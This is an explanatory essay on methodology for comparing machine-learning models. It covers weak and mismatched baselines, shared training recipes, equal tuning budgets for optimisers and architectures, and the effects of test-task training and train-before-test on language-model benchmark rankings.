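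A later study suggests that little had changed. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested five newer networks designed to infer a user's intent, such as buying a gift or just browsing. Each network scored below at least one tuned traditional method. For two of the five, the published code and settings did not reproduce the published scores.

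One of the original papers used lists of 64 numbers to describe users and items in every model "for a fair comparison". Shehzad and colleagues call this a mistake, because the best length can differ from model to model and has a large effect on performance. Holding such a setting constant as a control can leave the baseline badly tuned. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of the field's replication work, finds that this work has improved transparency and documentation but relies on a narrow range of datasets, algorithms and evaluation protocols.

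### Switching off the new component

Medical image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours in a scan, is a particularly clear example of what a matched baseline can reveal. The standard network is U-Net, and a program called nnU-Net, available since 2018, configures it automatically for each new dataset. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, the program's developers (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 model configurations on six datasets. They trained every model on a single graphics processor with the same memory limit and used the same five-fold cross-validation splits.

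Most of the newer methods failed to beat the original nnU-Net, but U-Mamba seemed to succeed. It adds Mamba layers, a recent design for processing long sequences, to a network that also has shortcut connections the original nnU-Net lacked. Isensee and colleagues therefore trained the same network without the Mamba layers, a control missing from the U-Mamba paper. The scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 100 as a perfect match. The table shows the version of U-Mamba that has Mamba layers only at the narrowest point of the network.

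| Dataset | Original nnU-Net | U-Mamba | U-Mamba without Mamba layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 83.08 | 83.51 | 83.69 |
| ACDC | 91.54 | 91.79 | 91.89 |
| LiTS | 80.09 | 80.40 | 80.57 |
| BraTS | 91.24 | 91.26 | 91.26 |
| KiTS | 86.04 | 86.22 | 85.98 |
| AMOS | 88.64 | 89.13 | 89.04 |

U-Mamba beats the original nnU-Net on all six datasets. Against the same network with the Mamba layers removed, it wins on two, ties on one and loses on three, and no difference exceeds 0.25 points. The improvement therefore came from the rest of the network. Repeating the original comparison on a seventh dataset would probably have given U-Mamba another win without revealing that the Mamba layers weren't the cause.

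The study also shows that some gains remain against a strong baseline. MedNeXt, a newer convolutional network, beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, but took 68 hours to train instead of 9. An enlarged nnU-Net with a similar training time, 66 hours, beat MedNeXt on KiTS and AMOS but scored lower on the other four. These results call for caution because the team was testing rivals to its own software and mostly ran them with default or automatically chosen settings instead of searching for better ones.

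*U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison by a different group, supports the same conclusion. It trained 100 variants of U-Net on 20 datasets and used 8 more to test them on images from other sources. More than 80% of the variants had no statistically significant advantage over the original U-Net on the kind of data they had trained on. The gains were larger and more often significant on images from other sources. *U-Bench* also found that 73 of 100 recent papers had not tested for significance.

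### Recent cases in language models

The same pattern appears in work on large language models. LoRA adapts such a model to a new task with little computation by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added alongside them. Researchers have proposed many variants and reported large improvements. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate.

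They then compared nine variants against plain LoRA on four language models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion weights, tuning the learning rate and other settings for each method. Once every method had a suitable learning rate, their best scores were within one or two percentage points of each other, and in one set of mathematics tests they spanned 0.84 points. But the best learning rates could differ by a factor of ten between methods.

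*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows that comparing methods at a single learning rate can be misleading. At a very low rate of 0.000001, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on a set of school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.82%. LoRA-GA starts with much larger corrections to the weights, so it can learn at rates that are too low for plain LoRA. Its eleven-point lead at that rate is therefore little evidence of which method is better when both have suitable settings. Across eight learning rates, plain LoRA had a higher best score than most of the variants.

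Optimisers for training language models from scratch have a similar history, but the new ones kept part of their claimed advantage when the baseline was improved. Their developers had claimed that their methods trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast. They tuned eleven optimisers separately on models of several sizes. The best rivals were up to 1.4 times as fast as the improved AdamW on models with about 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

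These results show that weak baselines are a current problem and that new test data would not have solved it. The LoRA results also show that a baseline needs suitable settings, and that giving every method the same settings may not provide them. The results don't show how common weak baselines are in machine learning as a whole, since researchers are most likely to re-examine fields where they already suspect a problem.

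### Changing one thing at a time

The vision-transformer experiments by Touvron and colleagues show how fixed baselines and a shared recipe work in practice. One of them asked whether a transformer's layers have to run one after another. These layers come in two kinds: attention layers, which exchange information between patches of the image, and feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. Write a for an attention layer and f for a feed-forward layer. In an ordinary, sequential transformer, four layers transform the input x₀ in four steps:

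x₁ = x₀ + a₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + f₁(x₁)

x₃ = x₂ + a₂(x₂)

x₄ = x₃ + f₂(x₃)

The parallel version does it in two:

x₁ = x₀ + a₁(x₀) + a₂(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₁)

Each layer in a deep network adds only a small correction to what it receives, so the second attention layer gets nearly the same input in both versions, and the results should be similar. The rearrangement keeps the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic the same, but it can save time because a processor can run two layers at once. A parallel model ran 45% faster when processing one image at a time, but this advantage disappeared with larger batches.

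The team trained these models with its adapted version of A2. It used a learning rate of 0.005 for ResNet-50, 0.004 for the smaller transformers and 0.003 for the larger ones. The chance of skipping a layer ranged from zero in the smallest size to 40% in the largest.

They then checked that the resulting baselines were strong. Their standard medium-sized transformer, ViT-B, scored 82.2% on ImageNet, compared with 81.8% under the recipe from an influential earlier paper and 78.7% to 82.3% under others. This check matters because a shared recipe that trains every model badly would be just as consistent but much less informative.

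The main comparison used two transformers with 257 million weights each. One had 36 pairs of attention and feed-forward layers in sequence, and the other had 18 stages with two pairs in parallel at each stage. The team trained both for 300 and 400 epochs, with and without LayerScale, which learns how much to scale each layer's output before adding it to the layer's input.

| Training | Sequential, ImageNet | Parallel, ImageNet | Sequential, ImageNet-V2 | Parallel, ImageNet-V2 |
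|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 epochs | 82.9 | 83.3 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| 400 epochs | 83.4 | 83.4 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| 300 epochs, LayerScale | 83.9 | 83.8 | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| 400 epochs, LayerScale | 84.1 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 73.5 |

In each row, the two versions had the same training, and their ImageNet results differ by at most 0.4 points, or at most 0.1 with LayerScale. Touvron and colleagues conclude that the two designs are roughly equivalent when the model is large enough and the training is good. In smaller transformers with 24 pairs of layers, the sequential version did better.

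Suppose the team had taken the sequential model's 82.9% in the table from an older paper and trained only its own parallel model, for 400 epochs with LayerScale. It would have attributed a 1.2-point gain on ImageNet to running layers in parallel, when all of that gain came from the training. A gain of 1.3 points on ImageNet-V2, from 72.2% to 73.5%, would have supported the claim.

Another experiment in the same paper has a control similar to the one for U-Mamba. The team replaced the simple first step of ViT-B, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, with a small network they designed. This raised accuracy from 82.20% to 82.54%, averaged over five runs. Because the new step adds a little computation, they trained a third model that kept the simple first step but had an extra pair of layers. This third model used more computation than the new design but reached only 82.35%, so extra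 computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

### How the shared recipe helps, and what it leaves open

Sharing the recipe makes the difference between two scores easier to interpret. If both models train for 400 epochs with LayerScale, neither can score higher because it alone had a longer schedule or the extra component. Both also get any general benefit of A2, such as that from its image distortions. The remaining difference reflects the effect of the architecture under that recipe, plus noise.

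Borrowing an existing training recipe also leaves a team fewer choices that it could fit to the test set. Using the same recipe for both models does not by itself give this protection, because the team could have developed that recipe through hundreds of trials on the test images.

A2 was developed on ImageNet, so it may be overfitted to the test images. This should matter little when comparing sequential and parallel transformers, because the two designs are so similar that a setting fitted to those images would probably raise both scores by about the same amount. Overfitting matters more for the scores themselves and for comparisons between very different architectures. For example, the ImageNet ranking of ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size reverses depending on whether both are trained with A2 or with a recipe designed for transformers.

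The second test set is a partial check on such inherited choices, and its results do not always match those from the first. Touvron and colleagues compared their two 257-million-weight models, trained with LayerScale for 300 epochs, with a wider transformer of 304 million weights. On ImageNet, the wider model scored 83.4%, which was 0.4 to 0.5 points below the other two. On ImageNet-V2, all three scored between 73.2% and 73.3%. Touvron and colleagues count this as a clear win for the narrower designs. The ImageNet-V2 results do not support a difference in accuracy, although the narrower models reach about the same score with fewer weights.

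A shared recipe also can't remove random variation. The team trained most models only once, with seed 0, and using the same seed for every model doesn't help, because a seed can be lucky for one network and unlucky for another. Five runs of the ordinary ViT-B had a standard deviation of 0.06 points on ImageNet and 0.26 on ImageNet-V2. If the larger models vary by the same amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.08 points on ImageNet and 0.37 on ImageNet-V2. In that case, the parallel model's 0.4-point lead on ImageNet in the shortest training run is probably more than luck, but any of the four differences on ImageNet-V2, which range from −0.4 to +0.6, could be due to chance. Five runs of each model would have reduced the 95% margin for the ImageNet-V2 differences from about 0.7 points to 0.3.

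## When does a shared recipe favour one model?

Sequential and parallel transformers are similar enough that one recipe can suit both. Architectures that differ more may need different learning rates, optimisers or amounts of regularisation (measures such as distorting images and skipping layers, which keep a network from memorising its training images). If the shared recipe suits only one model, that model has an advantage even though the researcher treated both identically.

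### Two recipes and two winners

Wightman and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about the same number of weights. For each network, they searched for the recipe that gave the highest ImageNet accuracy in 300 epochs at the same batch size. The best recipe was A2 for ResNet-50 and one they called T2 for DeiT-S. With T2, DeiT-S reached 80.4%, up from 79.8% in the paper that introduced the network. They then compared the two networks under both recipes (accuracy in per cent).

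| Model | ImageNet, A2 | ImageNet, T2 | ImageNet-V2, A2 | ImageNet-V2, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S by 0.3 points under the A2 recipe and loses to it by 1.2 points under T2. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons would look fair. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S leads under both recipes, by 0.2 points under A2 and 1.3 points under T2.

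ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-S under A2 is fragile because its score comes from seed 0, which gave an above-average result. ResNet-50's average over a hundred seeds was only about 0.1 points above the DeiT-S score.

The evidence for the recipe's effect is much stronger. Switching from T2 to A2 changes the gap between the two networks by 1.5 points on ImageNet. If every score in the table varies from seed to seed as much as ResNet-50's does, a shift calculated from four single runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so chance can't explain a shift this large. On ImageNet-V2 the shift is 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. The choice of a shared recipe can therefore change the gap between two architectures by more than the imaginary paper's one-point lead.

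Each column of the table shows the effect of changing the architecture under one recipe. Someone deciding which network to use would rather know how good each can be, and should compare ResNet-50 under A2 with DeiT-S under T2. DeiT-S then leads by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.3 on ImageNet-V2. The ranking of recipes also depends on the architecture, since A2 is better than T2 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and worse for DeiT-S.

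### Models that lost accuracy

Wightman and colleagues also trained 25 architectures with their three ResNet-50 recipes without adapting any settings. The table compares some of these results, in per cent, with earlier results for the same architectures.

| Architecture | Earlier result | A1 (600 epochs) | A2 (300 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
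| RegNetY-32GF | 81.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
| ViT-B | 81.8 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-rw-M | 84.8 | 80.6 | 81.9 |

Under A1, older networks similar to ResNet-50 gained the most accuracy, while several newer ones that already had modern recipes of their own lost accuracy. ViT-B was 3.5 points ahead of ResNet-152 in the earlier results but 1.6 points behind under A1. Neither figure is a good measure of the two architectures. In the earlier results, ViT-B was trained with a modern recipe and ResNet-152 with an old one, and Wightman and colleagues had tuned A1 for ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-152.

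Too little regularisation probably explains some of the losses. EfficientNetV2-rw-M did worse with 600 epochs than with 300. Its highest score, 82.3%, came from the 100-epoch recipe A3. Longer training normally helps unless the network has begun to memorise its training data. The problem can arise even within one family of networks. When Wightman and colleagues added regularisation to A2 for ResNet-152, its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.4%.

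When a shared recipe favours the older method, a win for the newer one is still informative. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes such a test of Muon, an optimiser that calculates the update for each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW scales the update for each weight separately. The researchers replaced AdamW with Muon in published training code and kept the other settings, including learning rates tuned for AdamW. They regard the results as a lower bound on what Muon can do. A loss for Muon would have been hard to interpret, because the learning rates could have caused it.

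### The ideal and its cost

Wightman and colleagues state the ideal in terms of their expression for accuracy, f(architecture, training, noise). For each architecture A, the researcher would find the recipe that makes accuracy as high as possible:

T*(A) = the training recipe T that maximises f(A, T, noise)

The comparison would then be between architectures at their best. They call this unrealistic, and their training times support that. One A2 run of ResNet-50 took 55 hours on four graphics processors, or 220 processor-hours. One A2 run of each of the 25 architectures would take about 11,800 processor-hours. Trying 50 configurations of each would take about 590,000, or 67 years on a single processor, and 50 is few for a recipe with more than a dozen settings.

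Money alone would not solve the problem. Researchers keep inventing new training methods, so the best recipe for an architecture changes over time. Scores are also noisy, so a search for the highest score will partly select for luck.

A more practical aim is to search equally hard for a good recipe for each model. The researcher tunes each model separately, but with the same number of tries or the same amount of computing, and chooses settings using the same data. The comparison then shows how well each model can perform after a given amount of tuning.

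### Winners that depend on the tuning budget

The answer can change with the cost. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed reporting a curve instead of a single best score. The curve shows the best validation score a researcher should expect after n random configurations. Nobody has to repeat the search for each n, because the scores from one search are enough to estimate the whole curve:

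expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

V is the score of a random configuration, the sum runs over every score v in the search, and P is the share of configurations with such a score. The bracket is the probability that the best of n draws is exactly v. If four configurations scored 70%, 74%, 76% and 80%, one draw gives 75% on average. With two draws, the best score is 80% with probability 7/16, 76% with probability 5/16, 74% with probability 3/16 and 70% with probability 1/16, so the expected best is 77%.

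That estimate is slightly too low, because the formula can draw the same configuration twice. Across the six pairs of different configurations, the average best is 77.7%. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one.

Dodge and colleagues applied their method to sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They tried 50 random configurations of logistic regression, which is a simple linear method, and 50 of a convolutional network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten tries, but the network overtook it with more. The best validation scores were 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for logistic regression. Reporting only those two scores would have hidden that logistic regression was better for anyone with little time to tune.

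They found a similar pattern when they measured the budget in hours. On a two-class version of the task, they compared a fixed vector for each word with ELMo, a pretrained network whose vectors also reflect the surrounding words. The fixed vectors did best with budgets below two hours. ELMo did best unchanged between about six hours and a day, and did best with further training on the task at ten days.

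Unequal tuning budgets also affected published rankings. In a 2018 paper, a model called DGEM beat three others at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the simplest baseline would need about 2 random tuning tries to match its published score, and DGEM about 20. With a larger budget, every model clearly beat its published score, and which one came first depended on the budget.

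A comparison can still be useful when the models had unequal tuning budgets. If the model with the smaller budget wins, more tuning would only increase its lead. But a win for the model with the larger budget could be due to either the model or the tuning.

### Optimisers and their search spaces

A tuning budget sets how many configurations a researcher may try, but the researcher must also decide which settings to vary and over what range. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argue that this search space may be the single most important reason for the optimiser rankings in the literature.

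Part of their case is mathematical. The momentum method updates the weights using a running sum of recent gradients, where a gradient gives the direction in which the error changes fastest. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, takes a similar average m and divides it, weight by weight, by a measure of the gradients' recent size:

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and v is a running average of the squared gradients. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and most researchers leave it at 0.00000001. But if ε is very large, √v has little effect and the step becomes roughly (η/ε) × m, which is the momentum method with a different learning rate. Adam can therefore reproduce momentum almost exactly, and with enough tuning it should never do worse.

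Earlier experiments had seemed to contradict this. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam produced less accurate networks than simpler methods, and *DeepOBS*, a 2019 suite of test problems for optimisers, also ranked it below them on some tasks. Choi and colleagues reproduced a sample of both sets of results, then tuned more of the optimisers' settings. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, Adam had the higher test error when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers reached nearly the same error. For a language model trained on *War and Peace*, plain gradient descent was slightly ahead when they tuned only the learning rate. When they tuned all the settings, Adam came first, momentum second and plain gradient descent last.

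The useful values of ε were often far from the default, and the best ones spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. Choi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet using NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε set to 9,475.

Giving all optimisers the same search space would not make the comparison fair either, because settings with the same name can have different effects. Nesterov momentum, for example, tolerates higher momentum values than ordinary momentum. Choi and colleagues therefore chose a separate space for each optimiser, based on preliminary runs for each task. They concede that the effort and past experience behind such choices are hard to measure.

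In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) object that a user with a new problem doesn't start with a search space adapted to it. They define an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings, and they require that distribution to be the same for every task. A method that needs a different range of settings for each problem therefore gets a worse score.

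Across nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice at every budget. On the classification tasks, tuning its other settings as well lowered average performance for budgets of up to 16 tries, and helped on some tasks only with larger budgets. Variants of gradient descent with momentum were about 20% behind Adam at small budgets and 10% at large ones. Tuning more settings therefore improved Adam's ranking in the experiments of Choi and colleagues but hurt it here, mainly because the second team searched broad, general-purpose ranges.

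Their protocol still uses information from a search that they did not count in anyone's budget. To set the distributions, they first searched widely on the benchmark's own tasks and kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result.

### A competition with fixed tuning rules

AlgoPerf is a contest whose rules apply these ideas. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl et al., 2023) proposed it, and MLCommons, a consortium that runs machine-learning benchmarks, organised the first competition. Entrants may change only the training algorithm, which includes the optimiser, its schedule and its regularisation. The organisers fix the networks, data and hardware, and measure how long each entry takes to reach a set validation score on each of eight tasks, such as image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

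*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) describes two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, an entrant submits either one search space for all the tasks or a list of five configurations. The organisers train five configurations on each task and count the fastest to reach the target. They repeat this five times with new seeds and take the median. This imitates a user running five machines in parallel. Under self-tuning, the algorithm gets one run with no outside help, so any time it spends searching for good settings counts towards its training time. The time limit is three times as long as under external tuning.

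The competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, which uses the matrix structure of the weights as Muon does, won under external tuning and trained networks about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a tuned version of NAdam. Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning and was about 8% faster than that contest's baseline. It was the only self-tuning entry to beat the baseline, compared with five entries under external tuning.

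The winners were more reliable than fast. Distributed Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight tasks. No entry reached the target on every task, and only one reached it consistently for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. To measure how much the uncounted tuning helped, the organisers scored the self-tuning winner under the external rules, where it would have come eighth. Even so, on the seven tasks that both completed, it was about 10% faster than the external baseline, which was tuned over five configurations.

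To deter entrants from fitting their algorithms to the eight tasks, the organisers also tested the algorithms on unseen variants of some tasks. Without these variants, only two entries would have swapped places in the ranking. That suggests little overfitting to the tasks, although the prospect of hidden variants may have prevented it.

Equal tuning on this scale takes a lot of computing time. Scoring all the entries took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, or roughly 394,000 processor-hours. The organisers now recommend running three repetitions instead of five and leaving out the hidden variants.

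### Speed-ups after separate tuning

The contest had no task that trains a large language model from scratch. Wen and colleagues studied this case and found smaller speed-ups than developers had claimed, because they tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals. For each optimiser, they started with settings close to those in its original paper, changed one at a time, and kept a change if it lowered the validation loss (the model's error in predicting text) by more than 0.003. They kept cycling through the settings until no change met that threshold.

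Shared settings would have been unfair because the optimizers needed different amounts of weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training. The usual strength of 0.1 was about right for AdamW, but the best value for Lion was about 0.6, and Kron needed about 0.5 to beat AdamW.

Repeating the full search for the largest models would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the best settings of smaller models and used it to predict settings for models with 1.2 billion weights. At this size, Muon's advantage over AdamW had shrunk to about 1.1 times. They checked the formula with a full search at the same size, but only for AdamW, where the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the formula predicted Muon's settings less well, some of the shrinkage would be due to poorer tuning.

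*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports experiments in which optimisers such as Muon kept their advantage in larger models only when researchers adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly as the model grew.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), some of the original team also preserved the gain by holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of controlling it through weight decay. At 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would need 20–30% more training data to match this version of Muon, compared with about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. The best learning rate also varied less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4, which makes settings from small models safer to reuse.

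Results from larger models also favour the newer optimisers. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated from their 2025 data that ordinary Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with a standard amount of data. But in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with several billion weights on trillions of tokens, and both Muon and a similar optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW. They rescaled the updates to a common typical size so that a learning rate could carry over from one optimiser to another, rather than tuning every optimiser from scratch at that scale. The weak AdamW baselines clearly inflated the early claims, but the size of the remaining advantage depends on how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune directly.

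### Where equal tuning falls short

Giving every method the same number of tries can favour methods with fewer settings to tune. If a third of the range searched for each setting works well, and a configuration is good only when all its settings are, then a random configuration is good with probability 1/3 for a method with one setting but 1/81 for a method with four. After five tries, the first method has an 87% chance of having found a good configuration, and the second has a 6% chance. After 50 tries, the first is almost certain to have found one, while the second has only a 46% chance. Real methods usually have one or two settings that matter much more than the others, so the difference is smaller in practice.

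Familiar methods have a further advantage. Researchers know from years of experience where to look for AdamW's best learning rate, so they can search a narrow range in which many values work. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure this knowledge, and conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured how much a small tuning budget hurts two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. They tried 23 configurations of each on two small language models and two image tasks, then calculated how far the best of a few randomly chosen configurations would fall short of the best of all 23, using validation loss averaged over the whole training run.

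| Configurations tried | AdamW shortfall | Muon shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon loses more at every budget. The figures depend on which 23 configurations the team picked for each optimiser, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that equal numbers of candidates don't cover the two search spaces equally well.

Which optimizer wins can also depend on whether the researcher compares them at equal data, training time or number of tries. With their chosen settings and the same amount of training data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs. But each Muon step took longer, and in the same training time AdamW was ahead on both language models, by 3% to 7% on the same averaged validation loss. Muon still won on the image tasks. The team used small models and a basic implementation of Muon, so the result on time may not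 hold elsewhere.

Tuning each model separately also brings back the choices that an inherited recipe removes, along with the risk of fitting the test set. Wightman and colleagues chose both the A2 and T2 recipes by accuracy on the same ImageNet images they used for scoring. With ResNet-50, A2 beat T2 by 0.7 points on those images but tied with it on ImageNet-V2. Seed noise could explain much of that change, but we would also expect it if A2 partly fitted the original images. Equal tuning budgets make this inflation of scores similar for both models but don't remove it, and it can still be larger for the more flexible model.

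A separate validation set avoids most of this problem with few drawbacks. Akhtar and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 to choose settings. They fixed all configurations and analysis rules before using the test set, then scored each chosen model on it once.

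## How can language models be compared when their training differs?

A shared training protocol is possible only if one group can train all the models it compares. Companies pretrain large language models, which means training them to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They use different text and different amounts of computing power, and many publish few details of either. An outsider can't retrain two of these models to find out which was built with better methods, because the data are secret and the computation would cost far too much.

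Researchers who train their own models can still use the same recipe for all of them. DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues, does this to compare datasets. The organisers fix the architecture, the training recipe and the amount of computation, and participants choose only the training text. They filter and mix documents from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, train a model with 412 million to 7 billion weights, and score it on 53 tasks. A higher score then reflects better data, at least under that recipe, although a dataset may score higher because more of its text resembles the test questions.

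### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe the advantage a model can gain from "training on the test task", which means any use of knowledge about a test during training, other than training on the test questions themselves. For example, the Qwen team included instructions with sample responses in its pretraining text, and the StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its text to resemble question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of data based on trial models' benchmark scores, which is also a form of test-set reuse.

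If test questions leak into the training data, a model may recall the answers without being able to solve similar questions. Researchers generally agree that such leaks are a fault, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) looked for leaks by giving models only the first 80%, 60% or 40% of a question and having them complete the rest. Qwen2.5 models could often reconstruct questions from older mathematics benchmarks, while Llama 3 models rarely could.

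To measure its effect, they compared 56 base models, which have had only pretraining, with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then, and fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

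Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the pretraining compute, and c marks where accuracy starts to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute.

The team then fine-tuned every model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table shows θ, in percentage points, before and after the models received this same fine-tuning.

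| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models' lead almost vanished, mainly because the older models gained so much from fine-tuning. The middle rows show a check in which the team deliberately created a similar lead. They trained some older models on the task, compared them with ones that hadn't had this training, and then removed the lead by fine-tuning both groups.

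The last two rows help to separate the effects of practice and leaks. In the usual versions of ARC, which has school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of answers. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they took a large lead when the team listed the answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Converting MMLU to the first format cut the newer models' lead on it from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so most of the lead probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests.

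Giving models the same fine-tuning can change which family looks best. As released, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose with computation in much the same way in all three families. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured as the rise in the best accuracy at each level of computation, shrank by a factor of about six on MMLU and five on GSM8K.

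Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. But a runner who has trained at altitude is faster in Mexico City, and a person who uses a model as released similarly benefits from whatever practice it has had, which the adjustment leaves out.

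### Fine-tuning every model before the test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same idea to 61 models with up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training examples and then scored it on the test examples. Every model got five epochs at each of three learning rates, and they kept the version that did best on separate validation data, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models. Each model therefore got the same small amount of tuning, but the learning rate could differ between models.

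The team wanted to know whether benchmarks would then agree on the ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Average agreement (τ) | Models as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open with the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
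| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks with prediction of new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Ignoring ties, an average τ of 0.52 means two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order on average, and 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The last row compares the benchmarks with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The text used was written in 2025, after all the models were released, so it can't have been in their training data.

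To test whether fine-tuning creates the agreement by making the models more alike, the team ranked the base models by perplexity before any fine-tuning and compared that ranking with the benchmark rankings afterwards. The average τ was 0.78, so the later rankings largely reflect something already present in the models. For models that had also been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), the average was only 0.51.

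Even when benchmarks agree, they may not be able to separate two similar models. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before, and models trained with more computation scored higher on it. The agreement in rankings may therefore mostly reflect large differences in scale.

Train-before-test measures what a model can do after adaptation, so it doesn't show how well the model works as released. It also can't remove the benefit of leaked answers, since a model that has memorised them still has them after fine-tuning. The method needs training examples, which many recent benchmarks lack, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. The selection of the 24 benchmarks also favours the method somewhat, because the team excluded six others for anomalies such as fine-tuning that failed to improve more than a fifth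 of the models.

### Prompts and graders as hyperparameters

Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model because they choose the wording of the prompt, how the model samples its answer and the program that reads the answer. Like hyperparameters in training, these settings can favour one model over another.

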